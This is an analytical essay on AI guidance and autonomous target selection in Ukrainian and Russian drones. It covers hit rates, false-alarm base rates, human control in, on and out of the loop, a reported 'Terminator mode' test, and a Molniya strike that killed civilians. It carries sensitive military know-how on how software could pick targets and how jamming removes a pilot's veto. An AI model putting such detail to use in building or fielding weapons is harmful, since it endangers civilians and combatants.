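The Institute for the Study of War had found no large-scale use of AI drones by June 2025 and called promises of an immediate revolution premature. It expected ordinary FPV drones to remain necessary in large numbers because they were cheaper. Its judgement holds up well for that summer. At the end of the year, Chivers still found that fully piloted drones far outnumbered semiautonomous ones, and the piloted drones caused most battlefield wounds.

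Bondar's scepticism is a bigger problem for the advertised hit rates because she had published the most influential of them. Seven months after her CSIS report, she told The Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. "War's also a business," she said, and an AI system "sounds really cool and sexy". Her report's figures came partly from companies that sell the modules, as have nearly all figures published since.

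The objection about scale no longer held in 2026, when mass use reached ten thousand Hornets in three months, mostly using AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) changed its assessment. Its *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) found in May that Ukraine had regained an overall drone advantage and that Russian gains were approaching zero. George Barros of ISW warned the BBC that the advantage might be short-lived because Russia would very likely develop countermeasures.

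For short-range drones, the choices of Ukrainian units leave more room for doubt. Fibre-optic drones have gone from about a fifth of those used by Ukraine's National Guard to 70 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). If a fibre-optic drone costs $500 plus $117 to $400 for 20 kilometres of cable, it would have to hit 67 to 98 percent of the time to match the $919 per hit of a guided drone with a 62 percent hit rate. If guided drones achieved the advertised 80 percent, the fibre-optic drone would need to hit 87 percent of the time with the cheapest cable, and could not match their cost per hit with the most expensive.

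The National Guard may accept a higher cost per hit because a cable gives the pilot control. It may also have found that terminal guidance hits less often in combat than its makers advertise.

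## Tracking a target and choosing one

A pilot who controls a drone through a cable can steer it until impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target before the drone takes over the steering for the last few hundred metres.

Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object. Software can also make this decision. When it does, a person sets, at most, the area to search and the class of object to look for. If no person approves the chosen object before the drone hits it, the strike is fully autonomous.

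A drone that only tracks its target is ordered to "hit this truck", while one that chooses its target is ordered to "hit a truck on that road". Both may carry the same camera and computer, and both fly the last few seconds in the same way, so a video of the dive can't show which order a drone was following. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, notes that until recently machine vision had been used on a large scale only to track targets that an operator had already chosen.

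People still make some of the decisions when a drone chooses its own target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose an object and bombed it, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. So for any strike, it helps to ask who chose the area, the class of object, and the object itself.

Tracking software can select a target by accident. If the pilot chooses a truck and the software loses it behind some trees, then starts tracking a similar one on the other side, the drone hits a vehicle that nobody chose. The drone's maker would still describe the system as terminal guidance.

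### What recognition supplies

A recognition network lists the objects in a camera frame. Each entry has a position, a class such as "truck", and a score for how well the object fits the class. In terminal guidance, the pilot picks one entry with a cursor, and the tracking software follows it. Without a pilot, software could pick the entry using a simple rule, such as choosing the truck with the highest score. The tracking, steering and dive would stay the same.

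Bumblebee and the Hornet already produce such a list, because both highlight possible targets for their operators. Letting the software choose from that list is a small code change, but trusting its choice is much harder because the network then has a more difficult task.

When a pilot has locked onto a truck, the pilot has already established that there is a truck and roughly where it is. The software only searches near the truck's last position, so a bus at the other end of the road makes no difference. A network that searches for its own target has to examine everything on the road, and it could mistake any bus, tractor or delivery van for a target.

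How much this matters depends on the mix of military and civilian traffic. The table shows how a hypothetical network would classify 1,000 passing vehicles if it spotted 90 percent of military trucks and mistook two percent of civilian vehicles for military trucks.

| Military share of traffic | Military trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
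| 50% | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 1% | 9 | about 20 | 69% |

The network performs equally well in all three rows. Nearly every vehicle it flags is military on a road used almost entirely by the army, but most are civilian on an ordinary road, because there are so many more civilian vehicles for it to misidentify. The restrictions on civilian traffic in occupied Kherson would therefore make such software safer to use there, whatever their purpose. Testers would learn almost nothing about this kind of error from an empty range with one military truck.

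Longer searches produce more false alarms. A ten-minute search at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 frames, so a network that raises one false alarm in every 10,000 frames will raise about two per search. Developers can remove many of these by requiring an object to keep its label over several frames. This filters out flickers and odd shadows, but not a bus that looks like a truck from above, because it will still look like a truck in the next frame.

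An operator who checks the list can reject a false alarm in a second or two if the picture is good enough, but if nobody checks, the drone attacks the wrongly identified object.

### What is still missing

A vehicle's type doesn't show who is driving it. Both armies use Soviet-designed trucks. Euromaidan Press' *Just reaching the front line has become very risky* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones hunting the buhanka, a boxy van that carries Russian troops and supplies to the front, but civilians drive buhankas too. A network could recognise every buhanka perfectly and still be unable to identify which ones belong to the Russian army. A pilot may know from a reconnaissance drone that a particular van left a brigade headquarters ten minutes ago, but the image the network analyses doesn't show that.

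People are even harder for software to identify. Kateryna Bondar judges that existing footage can teach software to tell a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian. This limitation matters mainly when the software, rather than a pilot, chooses the target.

Software that chooses targets by class also needs a closer or sharper view than a pilot, because it has to recognise a truck before locking on, while a pilot can lock onto a speck he already knows is a truck. If the software needs the truck to be 20 pixels wide, a drone with the example camera from earlier has to be within about 120 metres, which leaves five and a half seconds at 80 kilometres an hour. To get 20 pixels at the Hornet's usual lock distance of 300 to 500 metres, a drone would need a picture two and a half to four times as detailed.

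A person can mark the search area on a map, but the drone can stay inside it only if its position estimate is accurate. An uncorrected navigation error of two kilometres would move the whole search area, perhaps from a supply road into the next village.

Finally, the software must be able to reject every candidate target. If it always selects the best match, it will select something even on a road with no military vehicles. Requiring a minimum match score solves this in principle, but a strict threshold makes the drone fly past real targets, and a loose one makes it hit the wrong things. Someone has to decide how many wrong vehicles the drone may hit for each right one. Better engineering can reduce these errors but can't remove the trade-off.

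### The Fourth Law's five stages

The Fourth Law, which makes TFL-1, has set out a plan for drone autonomy in five stages.

| Stage | What the drone does by itself | Does it choose the target? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Terminal guidance | Steers to a target that the pilot has locked | No |
| 2. Bombing | Releases a bomb over a target | No |
| 3. Target detection and engagement | Finds an object and attacks it | Yes, unless a person must approve |
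| 4. Navigation | Flies to the area without a pilot | No |
| 5. Take-off and landing | Starts and ends the flight | No |

TFL-1 is the first stage of an engineering programme, and the order of the stages reflects what a company can build and sell next more than how much control people give up. Only the third stage involves the choice of target. A drone could take off, cross the front and navigate to a road by itself, then wait for a person to pick a truck. It would be more automated than TFL-1 in almost every respect, but a human would still be in the loop, meaning that a person has to approve each attack before it happens.

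A much simpler drone without the last two stages could still select its own targets if its crew flew it to a village by hand and switched on the third stage. A single scale from "manual" to "fully autonomous" can therefore mislead, because a drone's place on it depends mostly on how much of the flying the drone does itself.

In practice, the stages support each other. Software that can pick a target is most useful where jamming has cut the link to the pilot, and a drone can usually reach such a place only if it can navigate on its own. Once a company has built stages three and four, a person stays in the decision mainly because of a rule that the drone must wait for approval.

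### The Hornet and its operator

The Hornet has the capabilities it would need to choose its own targets. It searches roads far behind the front, recognises vehicles and can steer into one without a link to an operator. Published accounts disagree on whether an operator approves each strike.

The most specific account comes from the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard, which has flown Hornets around occupied Donetsk. Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* summarises an April 2026 report by the German newspaper BILD, based on footage and information from Azov. The software identifies and classifies objects, ranks them by priority and highlights them on the screen. An operator approves a target before the drone strikes. The footage shows drones marking Kamaz and Ural trucks in several steps before the operator confirms one.

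Shumlianskyi similarly says that the operator sees prompts with the type of each detected object and decides which one to engage. The defence ministry's statement in August that drones strike on an operator's command is consistent with this.

Approval at such distances is technically plausible, because Starlink can carry the drone's picture back to the operator. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a member of a Ukrainian unit says the unit fitted Starlink to its fixed-wing attack drones to strike deeper. The signal may drop in a steep dive, but by then the operator has already been able to approve or refuse the strike.

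Other accounts describe the Hornet finding targets without an operator. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24, in an interview republished by Modern Ghana, that the drone can "independently select its target" once it is over Russian-held territory, and that it can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle even without a connection to the pilot. Euromaidan Press writes that crews can program the targeting system to recognise buhankas and home in on them without an operator's help. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, published days before his report on Azov, covered earlier footage of Hornet strikes on trucks. Its headline suggests that the drone needs no operator, but the Azov report describes an operator confirming the target.

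Much of this disagreement may arise because some writers describe what the software can do and others describe what crews normally do with it. Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that the Hornet recognises military targets automatically and can steer to a hit after its operator loses contact. Both statements could be true of a drone whose operator approved the target a few seconds before the link failed, or of one that lost its link first and then picked a truck by itself.

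The evidence is weakest on that second possibility. Barros's remark implies that the drone can do it, but he does not describe a particular strike in which it did. Published footage can't show whether it has happened either, because video from a drone's camera reaches the crew only over a working link. A Hornet that struck without contact would usually leave no recording, so the available videos would show operators confirming targets even if unapproved strikes were common.

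Russian sources make the strongest claim. In *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, an article for the state outlet Vesti, Feshchuk (2026) quotes Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone company. He says the Americans have let program code both choose the target and destroy it, and warns that a Hornet could hit a bus full of children. *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, reports a claim that the Hornet has no advanced AI and confuses trucks with buses.

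A small neural network classifying vehicles from above could plausibly confuse trucks with buses. But that error doesn't show who approves the strike, since an operator with a blurred picture and a prompt reading "truck" could approve an attack on a bus. Kuzyakin also builds drones for Russia and spoke to media that have an interest in portraying Ukrainian strikes as indiscriminate.

His access to evidence is also doubtful. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces took apart a captured Hornet but did not have the software that makes it work. Someone examining the airframe and camera could tell that the drone is able to see trucks, but would need the software or records of real flights to tell whether it waits for permission to strike.

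Ukraine is interested in removing that wait. Mykhailo Fedorov, who announced the campaign against Russian logistics as defence minister and has since left the post, said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza, which reports his remark, adds that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. It does not identify the drones, so his remark isn't evidence about the Hornet. But if Hornets already routinely chose their own targets, there would be less reason to speak of tests.

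Most likely, an operator approves the target when the link works, but the software could probably choose one without him. It is unknown how often Hornets attack targets that no operator has seen. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, so even one such attack in every hundred flights would mean about 100 attacks in that period.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has described a test in which no operator took part in the decision. He spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and the magazine published his account on 10 June 2026. The test took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

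Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises the article, reporting that a team sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Kokhanovskyy called this setting "Terminator mode". The crew chose the area before launch. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) likewise describes drones set to destroy anything in a given area, and Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that everything "in this particular area will be dead".

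After launch, the crew could not watch or intervene. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Piloted drones later flew over the area to see what had happened and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", he said.

The software can't have treated literally "everything" as a target. To attack a truck and ignore a tree stump, it must have been trained to recognize particular classes of object. Kokhanovskyy apparently set no narrower limit for this mission, so anything the network had learned to find counted as a target. The developers who assembled the training pictures had made that choice, perhaps months before the flight.

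The result is also less impressive than the slogan suggests. If each quadcopter could attack once, ten drones hit three known targets. The others may have missed, crashed, found nothing or hit the same truck as another drone. No one has said how many targets were in the area, so it is impossible to work out a hit rate.

The later flights are weak evidence about the software. Images of two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck don't show which drone hit them or why. The fighting around Chasiv Yar in 2024 was heavy, and artillery or piloted drones could have caused some of the damage. There was no video from the attacking drones to compare with the wreckage.

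All of this rests on the account of one person, Kokhanovskyy, who is the manufacturer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since Ukraine's official position is that it does not field such systems. The journal's earlier piece said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and Wilkins's headline uses the same word, but Kokhanovskyy was confirming his own account, and the articles that repeat it are not independent evidence.

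A drone maker gains attention by claiming a world first, so he had a reason to invent or exaggerate the test. But the admission was awkward for his own government, whose embassy was hosting the event, and he claimed only three hits. If he had invented the story, he would probably have claimed a more impressive result. It seems more likely than not that some such test took place, but the details are much less certain.

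Tom's Hardware describes the mission as a one-off and reports that one academic saw this as a sign that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. That may be right, but the army might equally have stopped because of its own rules, because the drones were poor in 2024, or because piloted drones did the same job with less trouble. A single mission with no published record isn't enough to show which explanation is correct.

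### The Molniya at the petrol station

The evidence is much better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators had wreckage to examine. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team.

The drone, the autonomous version of the Molniya, flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio transmissions from any of them. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old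 student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Investigators made four findings in this wreckage and that of other Molniyas that had struck the city:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- Each carried a small Nvidia computer, a civilian product for robots that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computers held pictures of the terrain for visual navigation.
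- The code listed the kinds of object that the software had learned to recognise and attack. Propane tanks were reportedly among them.

The investigators could read the pictures and the code because they were not encrypted. They concluded from this material that operators program the drone to fly to a particular place, where it searches for a type of object it can recognize, such as a propane tank at a petrol station, and steers into it.

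The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that no person was steering or watching. They don't alone show that the software selected a target, because a drone can fly to a stored location without a radio link or target recognition, as cruise missiles did decades ago. The list of object classes points to target selection, but the public has that finding only from Ukrainian experts, who belong to one side of the war.

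Outside evidence supports some of the rest. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the product was its own. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Before 6 July, Ukraine had already found the same combination of a camera, a computer and no antenna, which makes it less likely that investigators misread one damaged aircraft.

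It is also unclear whether the software in a drone that hit a wall on its approach had already picked out a tank or was still searching for one, and no published flight record settles the question. The Insider and Tom's Hardware both report that it had chosen a target, while Meduza more cautiously describes how such drones "are believed to work".

The drone flew into the apartment building because the building was in its way, not because the software mistook it for a propane tank. A drone with ordinary terminal guidance could have done the same. A pilot with live video might have seen the building and climbed, so the lack of a person probably made the crash more likely. But the three people died because of how the drone flew, and perhaps because somebody had sent it to a petrol station beside an apartment building.

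Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike." People had decided to strike the petrol station, though a machine may have made the decision to strike a tank.

Russia appears to have moved quickly from tests to attacks. It began AI-guided flights of the Molniya in May, after months of testing self-targeting weapons. By July it was launching the drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves. Some exploded, but others failed to detonate and landed largely intact, giving investigators a lot to study.

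Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Ruberry reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both claims are consistent with Kokhanovskyy's story because it involved Ukrainian drones killing soldiers.

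### Area, class and object

The table places each case by who made the three choices. The Hornet has two rows because the accounts differ.

| Case | Area | Class of object | Particular object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot and his unit | Pilot | Pilot |
| Hornet, as Azov describes it | Crew | Developers and crew | Operator, from objects the software highlights |
| Hornet, as Barros describes it | Crew | Developers and crew | Software |
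| Kokhanovskyy's test | Crew | Developers, with no narrower limit reported | Software, by his account |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Operators, who chose one petrol station | Developers | Software, according to Ukrainian investigators |

People chose the area and the class in every row, though developers far from the front often chose the class by deciding what to put in the training pictures. The rows differ mainly in the last column.

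The cases in that column differ greatly in how much was left for the software to decide. If a petrol station has two propane tanks, software that looks for tanks there picks one of the two, and its operators know roughly what it will hit before the attack. If a road has one vehicle every 200 metres, a 20-kilometre stretch holds 100 vehicles, and a drone searching it without an operator could pick any that resembles a truck. Near Bakhmut, the software could choose anything the network could recognise in an area whose size Kokhanovskyy has not made public.

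A smaller area therefore gives some of the choice back to the people who set it, even when software picks the object, but only for things that don't move. The Molniya's operators could know months ahead where the petrol station was, but not who would be standing beside the building next to it.

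## What the operator decides and when control ends

The pilot of an FPV drone with terminal guidance makes his last choice much closer to the strike than did the operators who sent a Molniya to a petrol station. He selects one object in live video, usually less than a minute before the drone reaches it. How much control this gives him depends on what can change in that minute and whether he can still react.

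### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons sort human control into three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the software can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or can stop the individual attack.

People use these phrases as labels for weapons, but a pilot's control can change during a single flight. Suppose he locks onto a truck from 500 metres and loses his link when the drone is 300 metres away from it. Before the lock, the drone cannot attack without him. For the next 200 metres it steers itself but he can call it off, so he is on the loop. Over the last 300 metres he can do nothing. At 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour), he can call off the attack during the first eight seconds after the lock but not during the final 12. The drone's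 maker can truthfully say that a human was in the loop because the pilot approved the target, even though nobody controlled the drone when it hit.

Writers also use the phrases differently. CSIS calls Ukrainian practice human-in-the-loop because operators can override the automatic functions, but a power to override is closer to human-on-the-loop. The difference matters when the operator is distracted or his link is jammed, because a drone that needs his approval won't attack without it, while one he can only override can still go ahead.

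The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon, in a passage CSIS quotes, as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A drone that only follows a target its pilot has locked onto doesn't meet this definition. The Bumblebee drone is harder to classify. Soldiers of the Khartiia Brigade said in March, according to LB.ua, that it could work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. "Without a pilot" might mean only that the drone finishes a dive alone, or that it also finds the target.

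Diplomats have not settled the question of timing either. A draft text under discussion in Geneva proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint in March 2026. That wording could cover a decision made ten seconds or an hour before impact.

### Launch, lock and abort

The operator of a drone with terminal guidance decides whether to launch, which object to lock onto and whether to break off the attack.

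Launching a drone does not commit the pilot to attacking a particular target. The crew often knows of a target only from a reconnaissance drone, and after launch the pilot can still fly elsewhere or find nothing worth attacking. Crews also refuse missions, as Jajcay's team often did.

Locking on is the operator's most important decision because it determines what the drone will try to hit. The Fourth Law's head of testing told NPR that the company had safeguards against its drones going rogue and that humans select the target. Azhnyuk, the company's founder, told the same reporter that this kind of software can also "choose a target autonomously". The pilot therefore chooses the target because the company and the army have arranged it that way, not because the technology requires it.

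The pilot needs the video link to see that something has changed and the control link to abort the attack. A jammer beside the target mainly disrupts the control link, so the pilot may still have a poor but usable picture of a dive he can no longer stop. If a hill or a row of trees blocks the signal, he may lose both links.

An engineer could preserve the pilot's veto by making the drone break off whenever it loses contact. But a jammer that cut the link would then stop the attack, leaving little reason to buy terminal guidance. If the drone instead continues its dive without a link, the pilot can no longer call it off. A fibre-optic cable avoids this conflict.

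With terminal guidance, the pilot's last input usually comes after launch. A 20-kilometre flight at 25 metres a second takes more than 13 minutes, and a pilot who locks onto the target from 500 metres away does so 20 seconds before the flight ends. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once a drone is jammed, only the inputs made before launch remain relevant to liability, and human control becomes an illusion. This fits a drone that gets its orders on the ground and then picks its own target, but it is too broad for terminal guidance.

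### Twenty seconds or eighty

The table shows how far a person or a vehicle can move between the last human decision and the impact.

| Last human decision | Time to impact | Person walking at 1.4 m/s | Vehicle at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock at 500 m | 20 s | 28 m | 200 m |
| Lock at 1 km | 40 s | 56 m | 400 m |
| Lock at 2 km | 80 s | 112 m | 800 m |
| Launch from 20 km | 13 min 20 s | 1.1 km | 8 km |

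These times assume that the drone has to cover only the original distance. If the vehicle drives directly away from it at ten metres a second, the drone takes 33 seconds instead of 20, or 133 instead of 80.

A longer lock distance helps a drone hit a target protected by jamming, but it also lengthens the time between the pilot's decision and the drone's arrival. Manufacturers advertise a 2,000-metre lock as an improvement over a 500-metre one. At the same speed, it also quadruples the time in which the pilot may be unable to intervene.

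Armies have long accepted delays of this kind. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute, and the gunner can't call it back. But an ordinary shell falls where the gunner aimed it, while a drone locked onto a truck will follow it even if it drives into a village.

A soldier could surrender after the pilot has locked onto a target. This is realistic, since CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. If a pilot locks onto a truck from 500 metres and a man climbs out ten seconds later and raises his hands, the tracking software is still following the truck, and that task does not involve reacting to a raised hand.

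The pilot might not notice the surrender either. With the example camera from earlier, an arm ten centimetres wide doesn't fill a single pixel until the drone is about 40 metres away, 1.6 seconds before impact. A white sheet a metre across would be four pixels wide at 100 metres, four seconds before impact. Even with a perfect link, a pilot watching only the drone's own video could easily see the surrender too late. A reconnaissance drone circling overhead is more likely to show it in time. If its operator warns the pilot eight seconds before impact, the pilot could save the man's life, but only if the control link still works.

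A civilian who walks into view is a different problem, because the pilot would have to foresee him. During a 20-second approach, anyone within 28 metres of a parked truck can walk up to it. During an 80-second approach, anyone within 112 metres can, so the pilot would have to check an area 16 times as large. At the start of that longer approach, two kilometres away, each pixel of the drone's camera covers about five metres, so people don't show up at all.

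If the truck is moving, the pilot also has to consider the road ahead. Suppose it is heading for a village 700 metres away, and the drone is approaching from the side. If the pilot locks on at 500 metres, the truck travels roughly 200 metres before the drone hits it, well short of the first house. If the pilot locks on at two kilometres, the truck has been in the village for about ten seconds or more when the drone arrives. A pilot who locks on from that distance is in effect approving an attack anywhere along the next 800 metres of road.

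The tracker may also slip to another object, in which case the drone attacks something that nobody approved. In 2025, Heorhii Volkov, who commands the drone unit Yasni Ochi, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that trees confused the software in forests and that it could mistake a puddle with a metallic shine for a vehicle. The software has improved since, but longer approaches still give it more chances to go wrong. A tracker with a hypothetical one percent chance of slipping in each second would slip in 18 percent of 20-second approaches and 55 percent of 80-second ones. The real rate surely varies with the terrain.

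A pilot with working video and control links would see the marker jump to the wrong object and could take back control. Software can partly replace the pilot by breaking off the attack when the object no longer looks enough like the original target. This check needs no radio, so jamming can't defeat it. But a cautious setting would also make the drone abandon a real target that had only driven into the shade, and a unit that has paid for the drone may prefer a looser setting.

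Evidence that a drone switched targets may also be lost. Gerald Mako warns in Small Wars Journal that weapons with little or no data link can leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. With terminal guidance, the crew can normally record video up to the lock, which shows what the pilot chose. If the video then fails, the recording won't show whether the drone switched to something else.

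### What Ukraine's rules require

Ukrainian officials consistently say that people decide whom to attack. A Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2026) describes keeping a human in the loop on combat decisions as Ukraine's operating principle. Soldiers also say that people still make the decision to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). It is much less clear what written rule, if any, requires a person to make that decision.

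UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, reports that the defence ministry's current rules ban fully autonomous operation and that a person has to verify each target late in the interception. This is hard to reconcile with its later statement that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

Both could be true if the ministry has an internal rule for its forces but the state has no published policy or law. CSIS found in early 2025 that neither Ukrainian law nor policy defined "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system". Without a definition, even a firm ban would be open to dispute. A crew could approve a type of vehicle before launch, send the drone to a road and maintain that a human had verified the target.

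Two days before the UNITED24 Media article, Mako described the rule differently, saying that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception. Taken literally, this would ban terminal guidance, which the defence ministry wants in every drone at the front. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that the ministry's own Defence AI Centre works on steering drones onto their targets in the final seconds. Mako's version therefore can't accurately describe current practice. He may have simplified a requirement for human verification into a ban on AI. The word "interception" could also mean that the rule was written for interceptor drones, in which case it is unclear whether it applies to attacks on trucks.

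The public documents are more general. Ukraine's submission to the UN on military AI, written in response to a December 2024 General Assembly resolution, opens by acknowledging the technology's benefits and the significant risks of its misuse. A drone crew couldn't learn from such a diplomatic statement what to do when the link fails. Fedorov has described tests in Crimea in which AI systems selected targets independently, which suggests that any ban at least exempts tests.

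Ukraine's leaders have described autonomy as both a danger and a goal. In September 2025 President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that drones would soon be attacking people, "fully autonomous and no human involved, except the few who control AI systems", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race and AI war* (2025). He asked for global rules on AI in weapons and called them as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the speech text in The Hill Times' *At the UN, Zelenskyy urges action to avert a world of war*.

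Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office and a former intelligence chief, said that Ukraine and Russia had taken existing methods of drone control about as far as they could go and that the next stage was the full integration of AI. He called for "autonomous systems capable of independently identifying targets and maneuvering", UNITED24 Media reported. He said Ukraine already had such developments and they would soon surprise the enemy, but Euromaidan Press' *A surprise for the enemy* (2026) notes that he gave no further details. In May he called wars fought with "smart" autonomous drones inevitable and said that Ukraine had prototypes, RBC-Ukraine reported.

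Budanov did not say that these drones would attack without approval. The Hornet already identifies targets, and by most accounts an operator then confirms one of them. But Budanov was describing a future stage, so he probably meant something more advanced than the Hornet.

Zelensky returned to the UN on 23 September 2026 and said there was a real probability that AI as well as people would begin making decisions on the battlefield as early as the following year. "We need peace before we reach this point," he added, in remarks RBC-Ukraine published in Ukrainian. He also asked world leaders to slow the development of weapons designed to strike people. His forecast implies that AI was not yet making such decisions, at least not routinely, though "decisions on the battlefield" could refer to planning as well as individual targets.

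The two men's positions are compatible, because a government can want a limit on both armies and still refuse one that binds only its own. But that makes Ukraine's present restraint conditional, and the ministry could easily change its rule because it is unpublished.

### Does the operator only say yes?

Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks it matters little whether such a rule exists. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. In his view, everyone is happy if the operator agrees with the software and is right, but it changes nothing if the operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

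Adding the cases in which somebody is wrong makes the argument stronger.

| | Software has found a real target | Software has made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves | A hit, and everyone is happy | The wrong thing is hit, and the software shares the blame |
| Operator refuses | An enemy escapes, and the operator is to blame | Nothing happens, and nobody thanks him |

An operator who cares only about avoiding blame would approve every attack. He can blame the software for a mistaken attack, but has to answer personally for a truck he let go. Correct refusals leave no wreckage, so his commander may never learn how many mistakes he prevented.

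The best reply is that deference is a matter of degree. On a road where five percent of the vehicles are military, the hypothetical network from earlier would flag 45 military trucks and 19 civilian vehicles out of 1,000 vehicles. An operator who approves every target would attack all 19 civilian vehicles, while one who gives in to the pressure half the time would still spare nine or ten. Approval stops being a real check only if the operator almost never refuses, and an army could measure this by mixing known false alarms into training and counting how many its operators reject. Ukraine has not published such a count for the Hornet or the Bumblebee.

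Ukrainian crews have some reason to distrust the software, and those who have seen it misidentify objects are less likely to defer to it. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could spot, including tanks in a field, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. In 2024, badly configured guidance kits performed so poorly that many units lost interest in the technology.

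Better software could weaken this defence. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and that some are extremely difficult for the human eye to detect. If the operator can't see the target, he can't check the software's identification. He can only trust it or refuse, and Hoskins is probably right that he will trust it. A sharper picture, or a second drone with a better view, would give the operator more control than another confirmation button.

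The argument is much weaker when the person finds the target. A pilot using TFL-1 in its ordinary mode looks at the video, decides that a shape is a Russian truck and puts the cursor on it. The software hasn't proposed a target, so he has no recommendation to defer to. He may still be wrong or under pressure from his commander, but that was also true of pilots before drones had guidance modules.

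The crew may still defer to software to some extent, both before and after the lock. AI also helps Ukrainian forces analyse drone footage, so software may have directed the crew to that road. After the lock, a pilot who has taken his hands off the stick may assume that the tracker is right even when it drifts. Still, Hoskins's argument applies much better to trucks that the Hornet highlights than to a target that an FPV pilot chooses himself.

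Hoskins told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He expects that international law will always clash with this to some extent, but he doesn't conclude that Ukraine should hold back.

### The case for wider autonomy

Ukrainian commanders and developers are working with a shortage of people. Reuters puts the military at around a million personnel and the front at 1,200 kilometres, or about 830 people per kilometre, including those far from the fighting. Russia has more people to draw on. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed broadly agreed that Ukraine's central aim was to replace soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems. They considered this necessary for survival, and also pointed out that soldiers get tired and frightened.

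Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence AI Centre, made the same case to the Associated Press in April 2026, in an interview carried by Newsday. He said AI was "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." He said the aim was to be efficient on the battlefield, not to reach 100 percent autonomy.

Drone operators are scarce and in danger. Russia's Rubicon unit has made attacking them a priority, and drones that need less piloting could take off from further back. A developer in Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once.

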